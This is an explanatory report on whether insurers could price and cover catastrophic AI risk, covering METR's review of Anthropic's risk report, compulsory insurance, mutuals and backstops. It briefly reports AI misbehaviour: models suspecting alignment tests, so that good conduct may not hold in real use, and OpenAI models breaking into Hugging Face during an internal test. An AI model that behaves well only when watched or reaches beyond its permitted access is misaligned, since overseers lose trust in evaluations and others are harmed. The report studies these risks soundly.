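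The non-profit METR reached a less precise conclusion when it examined a real developer. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. An underwriter who relied on that judgment for a one-year policy would be assuming that the models wouldn't become much more capable during the year.

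METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer that read only the public version might therefore have charged too little.

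Some models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model behave better, but testers who see good behaviour can't be sure that it would continue in ordinary use. Boiler inspectors don't have this problem, because a boiler's condition doesn't depend on whether someone is inspecting it.

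An underwriter could decide to trust only the cases in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. In a test of 1,000 cases, that would leave about 40. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If the underwriter could trust all 1,000 cases, the equivalent figure would be 0.3%. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would help much more than running more cases of the same kind, which would lower the figure only slowly.

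An insurer can still set a price without an accurate probability. The nuclear insurers did so by judgement, knowing they could never owe more than the policy limit. Tests could help an AI insurer compare developers and charge the riskier ones more, even if it didn't know whether the typical risk was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. They could also reduce the extra amount that insurers charge when they are unsure of a risk. But tests can't yet estimate the probability of a loss reliably enough to justify a promise to pay billions of dollars.

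### Deliberate misuse and harm beyond the reach of courts

Anthropic warned investors that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail to stop them. Testers can measure part of this danger by asking a model for that kind of help, trying to get around its safeguards and counting how often they succeed. More of this testing would make misuse harder, but an underwriter still would not know how many people will attempt it or how skilled they will be. Attackers will also look for weaknesses the testers missed.

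It is also uncertain who would have to pay. A court might hold the criminal responsible rather than the developer, in which case the developer's liability insurer would owe nothing beyond legal costs. Trout sees a similar difficulty when several companies' AI agents cause harm together, because victims would struggle to prove which developer was at fault. Detailed test records could help establish the cause, but the insurer might prefer not to have them because they could also prove that its own customer was to blame.

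Some losses would never lead to a legal claim. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, set off a slowdown that costs the economy several trillion dollars. A restaurant that lost customers in the slowdown could hardly sue the developer, so neither the developer nor its insurer would count that loss when deciding how much to spend on tests.

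Human extinction is the extreme case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the company's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down. No court could compensate anyone after extinction, and Trout accepts that commercial insurers can't cover it. A test that made extinction less likely would be enormously valuable to everyone, but it wouldn't reduce an insurer's claims.

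He does suggest that insurance could reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. If the faults that could cause extinction could also cause smaller catastrophes, an insurer that pays to prevent the smaller ones will reduce both dangers. This is plausible for a fault such as weak monitoring, which could let a model do damage on any scale. But the insurer would need to cover the smaller catastrophes, and those would still be its only reason to test.

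### Excluding a risk instead of studying it

An insurer in the opening example can also exclude the catastrophe from its policies. That removes all $500,000 of its expected claims for little more than the cost of drafting a clause, while the $1 million test removes only half of them. The insurer gives up the premium it could have charged for the cover, but it may not mind if it can't tell whether the right premium is $5,000 or $50 million. Better tests could change this decision by showing insurers which developers they could cover at a profit, but an insurer that has already excluded the risk has little reason to pay for such tests.

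Insurers can quickly stop covering a risk after a disaster, as they did with terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it, much as many now cover AI. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude it, which most states granted within months. Trout and colleagues say the loss of cover halted construction and grounded aircraft. In November 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover again, with the government sharing the largest losses.

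Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer can pay for one disaster and then leave the market before the next. Research that would prevent losses ten years from now is worth much less to an insurer that expects to have left by then.

Many insurers stopped covering pandemic losses before Covid-19. The SARS outbreak of 2003 showed that a virus could empty hotels and close businesses, and in 2006 the Insurance Services Office introduced a standard exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. When Covid-19 closed businesses in 2020, most American owners who claimed for lost income got nothing. Some had this exclusion in their policies, and many others lost in court because the virus had not physically damaged their property.

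Insurers had good reason to fear pandemics, which can close businesses everywhere at once. But once they had excluded viruses from their policies, funding research into better ventilation or earlier warning of outbreaks would not have reduced the claims they paid. AI insurers could end up in the same position, since some are already obtaining exclusions for AI losses in ordinary business policies and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

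### The case that $20 billion is still insurable

Trout is more optimistic about all but the most extreme losses. The largest property and liability policies he found, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several, for total cover of at most about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion, so a $20 billion loss would take less than 2% of it.

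Cover on that scale would give insurers more reason to test. In the opening example, insurers responsible for the first $20 billion would save $10 million a year from the test instead of $250,000. They still wouldn't fund every test worth $50 million to society, but they could pay for substantial testing. However, if forty insurers each covered $500 million, each would save only $250,000 and would prefer the others to pay. The nuclear insurers avoided this problem by working through a single pool.

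In their 2026 plan, Trout and colleagues predict that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and research. They don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the collapse of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over AI. Their prediction therefore concerns losses larger than today's small policies cover but smaller than these disasters. Insurers could do useful testing for such losses, especially if the same faults also cause the disasters.

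The developers might not want to buy the cover. Trout assumes that American property and casualty insurance costs an average of 2% to 3% of the amount insured. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, although insurers often charge a lower rate for remote losses. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, could afford that. But if its managers believed that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.1%, the expected claims would be $20 million a year, and they would be paying at least twenty times as much to insure against a bill the company could already pay from its own money. Smaller developers need the cover more, but most could not afford it.

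## Proposals to make insurers cover catastrophic AI risk

Developers have little reason to buy billions of dollars of catastrophe cover, and few insurers want to sell it, so most plans to insure AI catastrophes rely on new laws. Trout proposed such a law in 2024, before he joined AIUC, and modelled it on the nuclear scheme.

Under Trout's plan, developers of the most capable models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be strict and exclusive, much as it is for nuclear reactor operators, so victims would not have to prove carelessness and could sue only the developer. Liability would also be capped. Trout doesn't give a figure, but he thinks that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful.

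The law would require developers to insure against this liability. One of Trout's reasons is that the developer leading the race is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and its premium would be based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own. He expects insurers to form a pool, as they did for nuclear reactors, which would inspect developers and fund research.

Trout doesn't say how much of the capped liability developers would have to insure. He later estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial coverage. Under a $200 billion cap, a developer with that much coverage could still owe $180 billion itself, and hardly any could pay that.

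*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that developers pay the government a compulsory fee, priced according to risk, in return for its promise to cover losses too large for any insurer. The developer in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, of which it could pay $20 billion. A fair fee for the other $80 billion would be $80 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $40 million, so the developer would pay for a $15 million test that did so. Without the fee, the same test would save it only $10 million in expected losses, less than the test's price.

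To estimate the 0.1%, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and earns more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. This can reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. But if a developer could save tens of millions of dollars in fees by understating the risk, the reward for honesty would have to be very large.

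### A narrow mandate instead of a broad one

In 2025 Trout compared two versions of compulsory insurance.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
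| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for dangers such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiary that insures just its parent |

Trout thinks a broad mandate would achieve little. Several insurers would probably compete to sell the policies, but they would charge low premiums at first and adjust them as claims came in. Google and Microsoft would use their own captive insurers, which aren't independent enough to challenge them. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. If it didn't, catastrophes would be a small part of a large portfolio, and one industry insider told Trout that the job of studying them might land on "someone's already crowded desk".

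With a narrow mandate, the insurer would have few customers and a lot of money at risk on each, so it could afford to examine them closely. It also couldn't wait for claims, because the first one might cost $2 billion.

Developers would have difficulty finding insurers to sell them this cover. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. He doesn't want a law that halts AI development because nobody will sell the required policy, so he would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that it can require insurers to join. Trout expects that the pool would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent losses.

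At an annual premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Large developers could afford this. Trout suggests the cover required of smaller developers could depend on their level of activity.

The policy would add little to what a rich developer has at stake. If a $100 billion catastrophe would already cost the developer $20 billion of its own money, a $2 billion policy raises the total at stake by a tenth. For a start-up with $500 million, the same policy would raise the total to five times as much. The mandate would therefore have to influence rich developers mainly by making them pay a yearly premium for a remote danger and admit an outside inspector. Losses above the policy's limit would still fall on the developer until its money ran out, and then on victims and taxpayers.

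### The 2026 blueprint's mutual, bonds and backstop

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues described how several sources of money could pay in turn for the losses from an AI catastrophe. They call the proportions in their diagram illustrative. CSIS interprets the diagram as showing roughly $500 million from private insurers, then an amount in the low tens of billions from an industry pool, then government money for losses beyond that.

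The developers' mutual would have to raise most of its own capital, though ordinary insurers would contribute expertise and some cover. If five developers insured one another for $20 billion each, a single total loss would cost every member $4 billion, about 25 times what the nuclear scheme can charge for each reactor. After an AI disaster, investors might also abandon the whole industry, just when the members needed to raise the money.

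Catastrophe bonds would let the mutual raise money from outside investors. Suppose investors put $500 million into a trust for three years, and the mutual pays them 8% a year on top of ordinary interest. They get their money back at the end unless a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, in which case the mutual uses it to pay claims. Because the trust already holds the money, victims don't depend on a reinsurer staying solvent. But setting aside the full amount in advance makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

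Trout and colleagues doubt that the price of such bonds would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is, although some people hope it would. They argue that investors know far less about the models than developers do, and that somebody must assess the risk before selling the bond. Investors also want extra for bearing an unfamiliar risk, so an 8% payment wouldn't mean an 8% chance of disaster.

Another layer would come from the developers that did not cause the accident. This "shared residual liability" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) is modelled on the state schemes that pay claims when an insurer fails. If one of five developers caused a $100 billion loss and could pay only $20 billion, the other four would owe $20 billion each. That would give developers a strong reason to monitor one another, but it might also bankrupt those that had to pay.

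A government backstop would pay for losses above all these layers. Trout and colleagues say the government could demand better security, greater transparency or a share of the premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computers.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but hold it back until better loss data exist, and to define in advance which events would trigger payment. It cites the NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. After that attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion, before settling in January 2024. Victims could wait just as long under an AI law that didn't define "catastrophe".

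Many of the blueprint's authors have a commercial interest in the subject. AIUC would benefit from almost any growth in AI insurance, and other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Two work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could gain from a cap on their liability or from public money to cover losses above it. The authors also include academics and researchers at non-profits, and the blueprint says that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

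### Weil's insurers in place of paid auditors

Several American bills would have private "independent verification organisations" check developers' safety. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to the blueprint, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would choose and pay these auditors, and would look for a lenient one. He would instead make developers carry liability insurance, so that the company judging their safety would lose money if it was wrong. The insurer could hire the same experts to check the developers.

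The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it wouldn't need to judge AI models itself. Weil doesn't give a figure for the minimum, but he would limit it to the "insurable layer", the harm that private capital can pay for. For harm above that layer, he suggests shared liability among developers and a public backstop like the one for terrorism.

Weil accepts that if a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold insurers liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme dangers.

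He also wants courts to punish near misses. Suppose one in every 100 accidents of a certain kind grows into a $100 billion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $20 billion of that. A court could add $800 million to the damages for each smaller accident, which would roughly make up for the $80 billion that nobody could collect later. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault while it was still causing small accidents. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-100 probability, and a post from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that the method fails for catastrophes that come without warning. Such awards could also make developers harder to insure, and the blueprint reports that scholars disagree about whether to expand or restrict them.

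Weil cites UL as evidence for his plan, saying that it earned its authority while it answered to the fire insurers who paid for its mistakes. The insurers did control UL, but by 1912 manufacturers' fees were already meant to cover its running costs. Its history therefore suggests that a developer could safely pay for a test if someone else controlled the tester.

CSIS replies that a public body would license the auditors, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar the auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but an auditor would still need developers to hire it again. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this auditing model, paid for the CSIS paper.

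### What the bills and laws require

The main American measures that Weil and CSIS describe rely on audits rather than compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, and Weil says linking the audits to insurance would take an amendment. Illinois and New York already require outside audits. From July 2027, Connecticut will let companies volunteer for verification in return for help in court. In Europe, policymakers have discussed compulsory AI liability insurance. Faure and Li warn in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* that insurers would have trouble supplying it and that companies should have other ways to prove they can pay.

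Changes to liability law also matter. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance would probably not work without liability. A developer that is not liable for harm has no reason to buy a policy, and an insurer that covered it would have no claims to prevent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It doesn't cap damages, but it also doesn't require insurance, so a developer could still run out of money to pay victims. By contrast, a 2026 Illinois bill with very similar thresholds would protect developers from liability for such disasters, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois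 bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

Federal politicians have also become more interested in liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, but companies may still fight over who pays. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

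Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth.

### What a mutual could test

A mutual would be most useful for funding research that every developer could copy. For example, developers need better ways to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has picked up signs of being tested. Suppose this research costs $20 million a year and would halve the risk of catastrophe at five developers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $20 billion of its own money. Each developer would save an average of $10 million a year, so none would pay for the research alone. Together they would save $50 million, and the mutual could charge each of them $4 million.

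If the mutual covered each member for $2 billion, its claims would fall by only $5 million a year. A pool owned by outside insurers would therefore reject the project. Developers who owned a mutual could still approve it, because they would also avoid losses above the policy limit. This is a strong argument for a mutual, but it assumes that the members take the 0.1% seriously.

The same money could pay for shared tests of whether a model can escape a sealed environment, or for a common record of near misses. Weil points out that better containment, monitoring and protection against theft would reduce both insurable losses and larger ones.

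Inspectors would need much more access than ordinary customers have. They would have to test models before release, with and without safeguards, and see how developers use them internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an inspector who examined only products on sale would have missed the danger. Inspectors would also need the parts of risk reports that developers don't publish, as METR found with Anthropic.

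Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer whenever it starts a major training run, releases a model for anyone to download, or finds that a model has abilities beyond those already tested, rather than rely on one annual visit. After an accident, Trout and colleagues want investigators to reconstruct the model's actions and, ideally, its written reasoning. Examining the model's internal workings might reveal more, but they think this is impractical for now because the tools are immature and developers want to protect trade secrets.

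Those secrets also complicate Trout's suggestion that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do for their industry's inspections. An OpenAI engineer could hardly inspect an unreleased Anthropic model and then return to work on a competing one. The mutual would need permanent inspectors whom every member trusted, and it would probably have to bar them from joining a developer soon after they left.

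### Can anyone price the risk?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can sensibly price a catastrophe that has never happened, which sceptics doubt, comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, Trout reports, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate, which proved roughly right, meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200.

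This is evidence that insurers can beat official experts with very little data, but it is one success with machines that changed slowly. Weil adds that insurers covered satellites and cyberattacks before they had long records of losses. Those examples show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they charged safer customers less.

Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. That is a good reason to expect a market for insuring ordinary AI accidents, but it is weak evidence that insurers would cover a $100 billion accident.

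Trout also replies that crude premiums could still discourage reckless expansion and that insurers can require safeguards without pricing them exactly. Cyber insurers have stayed profitable this way, but their profits aren't evidence that their customers suffered less harm.

### Would the developers control their own inspector?

Trout says a mutual would be independent enough because no single member could control its board. But in a mutual with five members, three could outvote the other two. The members might also all prefer to drop an expensive test that would delay all their products.

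INPO, the nuclear operators' own institute, is some evidence that companies can police one another strictly, but it had to involve a utility's board and the federal regulator before two senior executives lost their jobs. AI developers also compete more directly than most utilities did and have less experience with a strict regulator.

Trout would require the insurer to have a strong financial rating, which would make it harder for members to push premiums too low. This requirement would protect the insurer's ability to pay claims more than the quality of its tests. UL's 1968 rule, which stopped any one interest from holding more than a third of the board seats, would better protect the tests. Developers could fund the insurer while outside insurers, safety experts and public representatives held most of the votes.

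A mutual's members could also use strict standards to keep out a new competitor. American law exempts insurers from much of federal competition law but not from the ban on boycotts, so Trout says the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer. The members might still write a standard that only large companies could afford to meet.

### Lobbying and the loss of public expertise

An insurer can save money by persuading politicians to limit its customers' liability. Trout replies that victims' lawyers lobby against insurers' lawyers, that courts sometimes award more when they know a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence.

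Only the study tests the objection directly, and it looked at ordinary insurers, not one owned by a few of the world's richest technology companies. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill shows that developers lobby for protection without an insurer's help, but a mutual could give them a shared lobbying office. Insurers have lobbied both for and against safety rules. American car insurers campaigned for airbags, while British boiler insurers fought compulsory government inspection.

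Trout gives more weight to the danger that private inspectors would leave governments with no reason to build their own expertise. He replies that private inspection and government regulation can support each other, because the threat of regulation keeps private inspectors strict and insurers can try out rules that governments later adopt. Public and private inspectors do work side by side in nuclear power, but American reactors had a federal regulator from the start, so their history doesn't show whether a government would create one after insurers had taken over inspection.

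This objection is strongest against Weil's plan, because he counts it as an advantage that the government would need little AI expertise. But he also wants officials to watch for the extreme dangers that premiums don't reflect, which would require that expertise. If insurers stopped covering AI after a disaster, as they did with terrorism, a government without its own inspectors would have to start hiring them during the crisis.
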